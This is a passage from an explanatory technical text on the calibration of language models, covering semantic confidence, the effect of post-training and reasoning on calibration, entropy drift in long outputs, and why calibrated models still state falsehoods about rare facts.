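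A trigram model estimates its probabilities by counting. If "large" came after "Australia is" 3% of the time in the training text, the model gives "large" a probability of 3% whenever the last two words are "Australia is". With enough text, it is calibrated on tokens almost by construction. But it ignores all earlier words, so it gives the same probabilities after "The capital of Australia is" as after "The weather in Australia is". Those probabilities are right on average across sentences containing "Australia is", but they don't help find the capital. Ignoring earlier words is also why trigram models generate the gibberish that Kalai and Vempala mention.

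Modern models use the whole context, but an average over tokens can still hide errors about content. Suppose one token in ten determines the content of an answer, while the other nine are grammar and phrasing. A model always gives its top token a probability of 0.9. It is right on 70% of the tokens that determine content and on about 92% of the rest. Overall, 90% of its top tokens are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level when all tokens are counted, but it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the tokens that determine content.

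Differences in wording can also make a confident model look unsure. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France might begin its answer with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's" 35% and "The" 25%, so even its most likely first token has a probability of only 0.4. Multiplying the token probabilities across the sentence doesn't help, because any one full sentence may have a probability of a few percent. The model's confidence in an answer is the total probability of all the sentences that give it.

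### Grouping outputs by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues do this with a collapsing function, $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a possible output $z$ and returns the group that $z$ belongs to. The probability of group $k$ is the total probability of its members:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x).$$

The largest of these totals is the semantic confidence, $v$, and the group with that total is the model's answer. The definition works for any grouping of outputs, such as by language or by first letter, and a model might be calibrated for one grouping but not another. Multiple-choice questions are a special case in which each group is a single token.

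There are too many possible outputs to add up, so the experiments estimate the totals from 50 samples per question, drawn at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For mathematics problems with short or worked answers, a program extracts the final answer and puts it in a standard format. For trivia, a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, reduces each output to a short answer and judges which answers mean the same thing, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" count as one. The trivia measurements therefore depend partly on that model's judgment.

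Semantic confidence measures how much a model's sampled answers agree. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, stress that a model can have a confidence of 1 and be wrong in every sample. They also find that the usual estimate is biased upward because it uses the same samples to pick the most common answer and to measure its share. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5, the more common one has an average share of about 0.56 in 50 samples and about 0.62 in 10. The bias almost disappears when one answer is much more likely than the others. With 50 samples, it makes a calibrated model look slightly overconfident on close questions and could hide slight underconfidence. Wang and colleagues also study an alternative that picks the answer with one batch of samples and measures its share in another.

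### Adjusting the probability of an answer

Theorem 7 of Nakkiran and colleagues extends the link between calibration and local loss optimality from yes-or-no predictions to whole answers. It covers adjustments that multiply the probability of every output in the top group by the same factor $e^{\tau(v)}$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Here $v$ is the semantic confidence, and $\tau$ can be any function of $v$ with values between −1 and 1. For example, an adjustment might lower every confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 and leave the others unchanged. The relative probabilities of different wordings within a group stay the same.

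According to the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated for a grouping if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers its expected log loss. To see why, let $c$ be 1 if the answer in the text falls in the model's top group and 0 if it doesn't. The adjustment changes the loss on that text by

$$\ln\bigl(1-v+v\,e^{\tau(v)}\bigr)-c\,\tau(v).$$

For small $\tau$ this is roughly $(v-c)\,\tau(v)$. On questions where $v$ is 0.7, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the expected loss if $c$ averages 0.6, and a small positive $\tau$ lowers it if $c$ averages more than 0.7. So if no adjustment lowers the expected loss, the average of $c$ must equal $v$ at every level of confidence, which is the definition of calibration. The converse holds because the expression is convex in $\tau$. When the average of $c$ equals $v$ at every level of confidence, the expected slope is zero at $\tau=0$, so the unadjusted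 model already has the lowest expected loss in the family.

Lowering the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 in this example reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. For semantic confidence, this version leads to about the same bound as for yes-or-no predictions, $\sqrt{\mathrm{pGap}/2}$. The gap is now measured in nats per question, and the range of adjustments to the logit is the same.

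Here too, calibration is with respect to the text, since $c$ records agreement with the written answer, true or not.

### Making the adjustment one token at a time

An image classifier outputs a probability for every class, so it can lower one of them directly, but a language model can change its probability of answering "Paris" only by changing its token probabilities.

Theorem 10 gives the rule for doing this. Let $g_i$ be the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top group, given the question and the output up to and including token $z_i$. The adjusted probability of that token is proportional to

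$$p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau(v)}-1)\,g_i\bigr].$$

Here $z_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $z_i$. If a hypothetical model answers "Paris" with probability 0.7 and training should reduce this to 0.6, the factor $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. The table shows the effect on the first token.

| First token | Original probability | Chance that the answer will be "Paris" | Factor | New probability |
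|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "It's" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.732 | 0.390 |
| "Rome" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.267 |

The probability of "It's" falls only slightly, because that opening can still lead to another city. Applying the rule again after "It's" lowers the probability of continuing with "Paris" from 0.75 to about 0.66. The two ways of answering "Paris" now have a total probability of 0.6.

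To use the rule, the model needs the third column, and it needs $v$ before generating anything, so it must be able to predict its own answer. This doesn't require information about whether Paris is the right answer. Theorem 10 proves that, given these predictions, a small fixed-depth circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that gradient descent would learn it.

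### Which steps have proofs

Nakkiran and colleagues combine these results into an explanation of semantic calibration, which they present as a conjecture. Its three links have different levels of support.

| Link | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own answers, the adjustments are easy for it to learn. | Partly proved | Theorem 10 shows that they are easy to represent. |
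| If the adjustments are easy to learn, pretraining leaves none that would lower the loss. | Assumed | A theorem about idealized training supports a weaker version. |
| If no adjustment would lower the loss, the model is semantically calibrated. | Proved | Theorem 7, which also proves the converse. |

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in the middle row, which takes the idea that explains calibration in classifiers and applies it to corrections that affect whole answers. One reason to accept it for language models is that their developers, unlike those of the overconfident image classifiers, monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. But the assumption doesn't specify how much a correction must reduce the loss for training to produce it, and a reduction of 0.023 nats over a ten-token answer is only about 0.002 nats per token.

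Because of the subgroup problem, the assumption must also hold for each collection of test questions separately. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can correct its predictions for each collection separately if it can tell the collections apart, which is easy when one contains trivia and another word problems.

The argument covers only the model's top answer. Full calibration would require the probabilities of all the groups to be jointly calibrated, and the family of adjustments for that is too large to learn from a realistic amount of data. A model could therefore be well calibrated on its first choice but have unreliable probabilities for its second and third.

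Nakkiran and colleagues derive a testable condition from the conjecture. A model pretrained with log loss should be semantically calibrated on familiar kinds of questions if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This condition simplifies Theorem 10, which involves predictions at every point in the answer. It keeps only the prediction at the start, which is probably the hardest.

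### The experiments

The experiments cover models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Many appear in both a base version and a post-trained version. The questions come from four datasets:

- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.
- SimpleQA, short factual questions that its creators selected because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o found them hard.
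- GSM8K, grade-school word problems.
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics.

Each prompt contains five sample questions with answers, which set the style of the response. In the concise style, the model answers with a word, phrase or number, and in the sentence style it writes a complete sentence. In the chain-of-thought style, which the experiments use only for mathematics, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The sample sentences vary in structure so that the model will phrase the same answer in different ways.

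The combinations of model, dataset and style make more than 650 evaluations. Each one uses 10,000 questions, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and an evaluation with all 10,000 requires half a million sampled answers. The measure of calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that averages over nearby confidences instead of using bins with sharp edges.

A base model should find it easy to predict its own answer to a question like "What is the capital of France?", so base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, in the concise and sentence styles. Nearly all of them were calibrated in both styles on all four datasets. The sentence style is the stronger test because the model is much more uncertain about phrasing, while its uncertainty about the answer need not change. The models were also calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer at once, so difficult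 subject matter does not by itself prevent calibration.

Theorem 7 depends on log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training with other objectives, though it doesn't rule it out. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. An objective that only rewards preferred answers can cause overconfidence for the same reason as the linear score in the Canberra example. Its expected value is highest when the model always gives the answer with the best expected reward.

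Comparing three related models helps separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of the rest of post-training. The first is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. The second is a descendant trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which still uses log loss but on example answers. The third is a descendant trained with SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. We would expect this pattern if changing the objective harms calibration, but the evidence comes from a single model family, and the DPO stage also introduced new data.

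The November 2025 abstract of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper attributes the miscalibration to instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning, while the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison supports a narrower claim than the later wording, since SFT is also a form of instruction-tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also traces most of the miscalibration of six open models on multiple-choice questions to post-training, but does not separate the stages of post-training.

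### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

A model that works through a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, since otherwise it wouldn't need the reasoning. So the condition for semantic calibration fails when a chain of thought helps the model find the answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues expected calibration to fail in those cases too.

On both mathematics datasets, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately and miscalibrated when they reasoned first. Reasoning made them more accurate but also underconfident. The underconfidence arises because scattered mistakes lower semantic confidence without changing which answer is most common. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a word problem reach the correct answer, while the other 20 contain slips that lead to many different numbers. The most common answer is correct, but its confidence is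 only 0.6. If most problems go this way, the model is right nearly 100% of the time at a confidence of around 0.6.

These models miss a large reduction in loss. In the invented example, if the written solutions always reach the majority answer, raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.8 would lower the loss by about 0.29 nats per solution, more than ten times the reduction in the earlier example with 0.7 and 0.6. But a model could make this adjustment only if it could predict, at each step of a calculation, which continuations were likely to end at the majority answer. In the first few words of a solution, all continuations may seem equally likely to reach it.

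The theory predicts that models lose calibration here, but not whether they become overconfident or underconfident. The argument about scattered mistakes is an after-the-fact account of the underconfidence. With a chain of thought, post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

### Predicting calibration without correct answers

Nakkiran and colleagues checked the self-prediction condition more directly. They sampled 50 answers per question from a base model, reduced each to its short form, and trained a LoRA adapter to produce those short answers from the question alone. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a network while leaving its original weights fixed. For chain-of-thought answers, the adapter had to skip the reasoning and produce the final answer the model would have reached.

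The researchers then measured how closely the adapter matched the model on 2,000 held-out questions from GSM8K, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions of short answers. This procedure doesn't use the correct answers, so a developer could in principle predict whether a model is calibrated on a set of questions without an answer key.

The test covered five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles. The models were well calibrated where the divergence was small. The divergence was large in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model in the sentence style, and so were the calibration errors.

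This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 15 cases in one model family and one dataset. Much of the correlation comes from the difference between chain-of-thought and direct answers, which might affect calibration for some other reason. The smallest model's result in the sentence style is stronger evidence. That model answered directly, so under the rule that base models are calibrated without reasoning, it should have been calibrated. It was poorly calibrated, as the adapter test predicted.

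### Calibration and capability

Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models answering directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because larger and better-trained models answer more questions correctly and developers often don't publish how much data and computation they used. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were generally well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, found better calibration in larger models, so the lack of correlation may be specific to sampled, open-ended answers.

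The lack of a correlation fits the explanation. A weak model can spread its samples over many answers and be right as rarely as its low confidence implies. To be calibrated, it needs to predict its own guesses, which may require much less knowledge than guessing correctly.

Among overconfident models, accuracy and calibration can correlate simply because accuracy limits how large the calibration error can be. A model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so an overconfident model's calibration error can be as large as 0.60 at 40% accuracy but can't exceed 0.10 at 90%. Apart from the effect of this limit, overconfident models showed little relation between accuracy and calibration.

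### Limits and later evidence

The experiments cover only four datasets and measure confidence as the share of sampled answers that agree, so the results may not carry over to confidence that a model states in words. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different results on questions built around common misconceptions, which fall outside the conditions of the theory. Measuring semantic confidence also takes a lot of compute, because it requires drawing dozens of answers to every question, so the method is more useful for research than for everyday products.

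The closest follow-up seems to conflict with the result on reasoning. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of measuring confidence in long answers to scientific and mathematical questions from seven datasets. They found that only agreement between final answers was well calibrated, even after many steps of reasoning. They present this as extending semantic calibration beyond short, single-step answers, although the earlier experiments did include chains of thought.

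The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this part because they handled the long-form tasks poorly, so their result cannot show whether base models are underconfident. Post-training may also create calibration in a way unrelated to log loss, and the theory allows this.

But the post-trained models in the earlier experiments were miscalibrated on GSM8K, one of the seven datasets, so a disagreement remains. It may come partly from the measurements. Müller and colleagues used 250 questions per dataset and 10 samples per question or answer option. With 25 questions in a bin, the standard error of the bin's accuracy can reach 10 percentage points. The upward bias in the most common answer's share can also be larger with only 10 samples, which would hide some underconfidence.

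Their comparison of methods relies heavily on the correlation between each bin's confidence and accuracy, alongside reliability diagrams and ECE. Correlation is a weaker standard than calibration. If bins centered on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 had accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would be underconfident by 40 percentage points in the lowest bin. A direct test would give base and post-trained versions of the same models the same reasoning problems, with at least 50 samples each and a separate batch for measuring confidence. Wang and colleagues use separate batches, but they test commercial post-trained models, so their work does not settle the question for base models either.

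## What measurements of pretrained models show

Most other measurements of base models use multiple-choice questions, which remove the problem of wording because each answer is a single letter. Good calibration on these questions supports the second step of the argument from log loss to truth, that pretraining removes simple miscalibration. It hardly tests the third step, from tokens to answers, because the format already reduces each answer to one token. With four options, a model could also be calibrated by giving every letter a probability of 0.25, much as the constant predictor is calibrated without distinguishing between cases.

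### Multiple-choice questions and their format

Earlier work on language models, including a 2020 study by Desai and Durrett, had typically found that predictions needed adjusting before they were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models needed no adjustment. They tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, and on several other sets. These included MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and LogiQA, whose logic questions are hard for language models. The largest models were well calibrated on all these tests, even on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

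Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five example questions with answers. Across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration error had no noticeable correlation.

Calibration depended heavily on how the question was laid out. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the whole answer. The argument probably fails at its third step in this format, because wording matters again.

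A second change kept the letters but replaced the last option with "none of the above". On MMLU this lowered accuracy sharply and made calibration for that option much worse. Even the largest model gave it too little probability, and including five or twenty examples in the prompt did not fix the problem. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the ordinary format only requires a model to compare concrete options, whereas "none of the above" requires it to judge each one separately. Another possible cause is that the phrase is seldom the right answer in ordinary text. The fourth step would then fail, because the proportions in the text would differ from those in the modified test. But the examples did not help the model correct for that difference, as they should have if this were the cause.

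Other tests of prompted models have found worse calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) cites a broad 2023 evaluation in which language models were almost always miscalibrated and overconfident on classification tasks. Since layout alone can change the result this much, a claim that a model is calibrated needs to specify the prompt. This sensitivity is consistent with the theory, because the theory's guarantees are weak for small groups and text with an unusual layout is a tiny share of the training data.

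### Rating answers and predicting success

Kadavath and colleagues also turned open questions into multiple-choice ones by giving the model a question and a proposed answer, then asking whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model assigned to the letter A, which they call P(True), as its confidence in the answer. When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

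Models were less accurate at rating their own answers. A model only samples answers to which it gives some probability, so it tends to rate even the wrong ones as plausible. Models of every size classified answers written by smaller models more accurately. With no examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer is correct, was usually near 50% for its own answers and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers.

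In a different experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, which the paper calls P(IK), for "I know". They added a small extra output to the network for this prediction and sampled 30 answers to each question to create the training labels. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then trained the model to minimize log loss on these labels. Because the model was predicting whether an answer was correct, rather than the next token as in pretraining, the theory predicts calibration about correctness without an extra assumption relating text to truth, provided the answer key is right.

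The larger models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other kinds of questions they were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. The table shows the largest model's AUROC and Brier score. AUROC is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher predicted probability than one it can't, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probability. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

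| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |

After training on trivia alone, the model's probabilities distinguished the arithmetic problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, but they were far from the right values. On missing-word questions, its predictions were worse than a constant 50% because it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Training on all four kinds of question (second column) removed most of the problem. The calibration produced by log loss is evidently specific to the kinds of question in the training data, and may not carry over to new kinds even when the model ranks those questions well.

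P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and similar ability, but with different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. The second model's averages were 0.477 and 0.409. These differences of about six percentage points suggest that P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but not much.

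The predictions also rose when the prompt included relevant information. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It was 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the model had been trained to make these predictions only on questions without accompanying text.

### Before and after post-training

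OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report plots the model's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training, which included reinforcement learning. Each plot compares the probability the model assigned to each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

The first number is very small, partly because of the method. The plots count all four answer letters for each question, and many of the wrong options have probabilities close to zero, where large errors are rare. Kadavath and colleagues note that counting only the model's top choice gives a larger error. Both GPT-4 figures use the four-letter method, so it doesn't explain the increase.

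The assistant that Kadavath and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences also looked badly miscalibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. If a model gives one of four answers a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, that temperature changes these to about 0.68 and 0.11. Since the same temperature worked on all three tests, the training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

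More recently, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to open-ended questions. It tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families, whose developers have released both base and post-trained versions, and measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. On TriviaQA, the base model was better calibrated than its post-trained successor in all three families.

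They then used the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. The post-trained model writes an answer, and its original confidence is replaced by the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens, given the question. This requires no labeled answers. The table gives the ECE before and after the replacement.

| Questions | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Olmo 2, 7B |
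|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.21 → 0.03 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.23 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.16 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.32 | 0.45 → 0.21 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.11 → 0.04 | 0.26 → 0.04 | 0.25 → 0.05 |

The base model's probabilities are better in every case. They are good on MMLU and, at least for two of the models, on TriviaQA. On the other three sets, the errors are large, ranging from 0.16 to 0.32. At face value, those errors would contradict the finding that base models are calibrated when they answer directly.

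There are two reasons not to take them at face value. First, the base model is scoring answers that another model chose, so theorems about its own top answer don't apply. Second, average token probability is a poor estimate of an answer's probability. Suppose a name has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.3 and the other two 0.95 each, because the first token makes the rest easy to guess. The whole name has a probability of 0.27, but the average is 0.73. Even a base model with perfect semantic calibration could look very overconfident by this measure. The difference is smaller when answers are only a token or two long, and it vanishes when the answer is a single letter, as on MMLU.

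The same method worked better with larger models. For the post-trained Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, the error fell from 0.34 at 7 billion parameters to 0.21 at 72 billion. With the base model's probabilities, it fell from 0.11 to 0.04.

Olmo 2's developers released a version from each stage of post-training, which helps show where calibration worsens. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.027 when the base model scored the final model's answers. It was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after direct preference optimization and 0.212 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Most of the error was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log loss.

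This fits poorly with the results for the Mistral models in the semantic-calibration study, where supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration much less than preference optimization did. The two studies measured confidence differently and used different fine-tuning data. Log loss trains a model to match whatever text it is given, so fine-tuning on a narrow set of confident answers could cause overconfidence on other questions. Small fine-tuning sets are also easier to memorize, as in the experiment with repeated images. Neither study separates these causes, so a change of objective can't be the whole explanation for how post-training affects calibration.

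Tan and colleagues found that much of the lost calibration can be recovered from the post-trained model's internal features. They trained a single linear layer to convert the model's final features into the base model's, then computed the confidence from the converted features. The average ECE across the settings in the table was 0.186, compared with 0.164 when the base model itself did the scoring. Like the temperature of 2.5, this simple correction restored much of the lost calibration, although it has many more adjustable parameters.

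### When the text states the odds

Some sentences contain enough information to calculate the right probabilities for what comes next. If a bag holds 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones and someone takes one without looking, the probability of red is 17/116. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' next-token probabilities match such odds. They used eight open models in both base and chat (post-trained) versions, and four OpenAI chat models.

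One set of problems involved drawing colored objects. Another asked for a number drawn evenly from a short interval, such as the whole numbers from 2 to 4. The researchers measured the distance between the model's probabilities for the valid options and the correct probabilities. When the probabilities of two options sum to 1, this distance is √2 times the error in either one. The table gives the range across the eight open models.

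| Measurement | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Colors: total probability on the two options | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| Colors: distance from the right odds | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Colors: entropy compared with the right value, in bits | +0.02 to +0.13 | −0.67 to −0.11 |
| Intervals: total probability on valid numbers | 0.82 to 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Intervals: distance from the right odds | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.71 |

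The chat models' main fault was putting too much probability on one option. With 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%. The chat models performed badly even though their prompts asked for probabilities that matched the numbers, while the base models just continued the sentence.

The base models' scores on colors are harder to interpret because the distance reflects both how much probability a model gives to words other than the two colors and how inaccurately it divides the rest between them. The base models gave much of their probability to other words, many of which would also have continued the sentence grammatically. For a draw from 51 purple and 98 white objects, a model that put only 0.38 on the two colors but divided it perfectly would still have a distance of about 0.46. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B put an average of 0.38 on the colors and had an average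 distance of 0.55, so the probability it gave to other words could account for most of its score. The entropy figures, which describe how a model divides the probability it gives to the two colors, show that base models split it a little too evenly.

The base models did much better than their chat versions on intervals, where nearly all the probability went to valid numbers. The base models gave their most likely number an average probability of 0.28, close to the ideal of 0.23, while the chat versions gave theirs 0.66. Lovering and colleagues partly attribute the base models' advantage to low probability on the valid options, but they measured that probability at 0.82 to 0.96, which is too high to explain much of the advantage.

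Irrelevant details of the prompt also changed the result. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 combinations of numbers. With 51 purple objects and 98 white ones, it gave purple a probability of 0.998 instead of the correct 0.34. When white came first, it tended to choose whichever color had the higher count. If the probabilities came from the numbers, the order of the colors should not matter.

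This test is stricter than confidence calibration, which only requires probabilities to be right on average at each level of confidence. A rule that always gives the more numerous color a probability of 1 has an average distance of 0.47, which implies that this color's average share was about 0.67. A model that always gave that color 0.67 would therefore have perfect confidence calibration if someone drew the objects, even though it ignored how large the difference between the colors was. Lovering and colleagues report that a similar rule, which always gives the more numerous color 0.7, had an average distance of 0.15 and beat every model they tested.

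It is unclear which step of the argument fails here. If outcomes in ordinary text follow the stated odds, a base model that ignores the odds could lower its loss by using them, so the second step fails for these sentences. But the outcomes may not follow the odds, because writers choose a color that suits the story and people are bad at imitating chance. In a heads-or-tails guessing game in the same study, only 7% of the sequences that volunteers produced passed a statistical test for randomness. If written outcomes don't follow the odds, the fourth step fails, and a model could predict the text perfectly and still get the marbles wrong. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to count how human-written sentences of this kind continue. Lovering and colleagues counted how often the numbers themselves occur in a large text collection, which doesn't settle the question.

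### Drift over long outputs

The measurements so far concern a single token or a short answer. Cao and colleagues studied whole passages, using a property called entropy calibration. Let $p$ be the distribution of human text and $q$ the model's distribution. The model is entropy calibrated if

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log q(y)]}_{H(q)}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y)]}_{L(q)}.$$

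The left side is the entropy, the model's average uncertainty over text that it generates, and the right side is its log loss on human text. Generated text tends to become incoherent if the entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

Researchers tested base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human-written text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. On the human text, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on. On the model's own text, the entropy per token kept rising, so the gap between entropy and log loss grew.

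During pretraining, the context is always text from the training data, but during generation it increasingly consists of the model's own output. One odd token makes the context slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes another odd token more likely. Log loss doesn't measure predictions in contexts that never occur in training, so a model can predict human text well and still drift when continuing its own. Good token probabilities on human text therefore don't produce a good distribution over whole passages, and the third step fails for long outputs.

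Entropy calibration also has a direct connection to local loss optimality. Suppose an adjustment raises the probability of every possible passage to the power $\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The slope of the log loss at $\beta=1$, where nothing changes, is

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\beta}L(q_\beta)\right|_{\beta=1}=L(q)-H(q).$$

If the entropy is higher than the log loss, the slope is negative, and a slightly larger $\beta$ would lower the loss. The drift therefore means that a one-parameter adjustment would improve the model, but pretraining did not make it. The adjustment is simple to write down but very hard to compute, because rescaling requires a sum over every possible passage.

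Ordinary temperature scaling works one token at a time and is easy to compute. Lowering the temperature makes a model more confident. When Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 on base models, entropy fell but log loss rose. Together with the earlier result, this fits the idea that pretraining removes only the miscalibration that a model can easily learn to correct.

Larger models drift almost as much as smaller ones on ordinary prose. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the fitted trends imply that the gap shrinks by about a quarter on prose and by somewhat more than half on code when model size increases tenfold. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, size made almost no difference on prose.

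Cao and colleagues explain the contrast with a simplified model in which generation goes wrong after any token that appeared exactly once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating such a token scales as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. For the code they tested, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −0.33, which is close to the measured trend. This agreement is encouraging but is based on three datasets.

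Chat models can nevertheless write long, coherent texts. In these tests, post-training lowered the entropy but raised the log loss on human text, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy instead of too much. Post-training also makes a model's output less varied.

Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could in principle avoid this trade-off, correcting the entropy without raising the log loss, if it can accurately predict how uncertain the rest of the passage would be after each possible next token. The procedure lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unusually uncertain continuations. Adjusting a whole answer one token at a time also requires predictions about the text that follows, but this procedure's predictions must cover hundreds of tokens, and as written it would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

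## Why a calibrated model states falsehoods about rare facts

Even a perfectly calibrated model gives wrong answers, and when it answers by sampling, its probabilities determine how many. Suppose a model gives answer $i$ to a question a probability of $p_i$, and its full answer distribution is calibrated, so that answer $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. (This is a stronger assumption than semantic calibration, which covers only the top answer.) The model names answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that answer is then right with probability $p_i$, so

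$$P(\text{correct})=\sum_i p_i^2.$$

| Answer distribution | Right when sampling | Right when choosing the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.5, and five answers at 0.1 | 30% | 50% |
| 365 dates at 1/365 each | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last row describes a model with no information about a person's birthday. It is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong 364 times in 365, because it gives each date it names a probability of 1/365 (ignoring leap years). Choosing the most probable answer would help in the other rows, but here all the dates are equally probable.

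Log loss trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the 365 possible birthdays when nothing else in the data reveals the right one. If an obituary then gives the date, the model's loss on it is $\ln 365\approx5.9$ nats, and no other distribution has a lower loss on average. But when the model generates text, it states a single date, and nothing in the sentence shows that the date had a probability of only 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season.

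### Generative calibration

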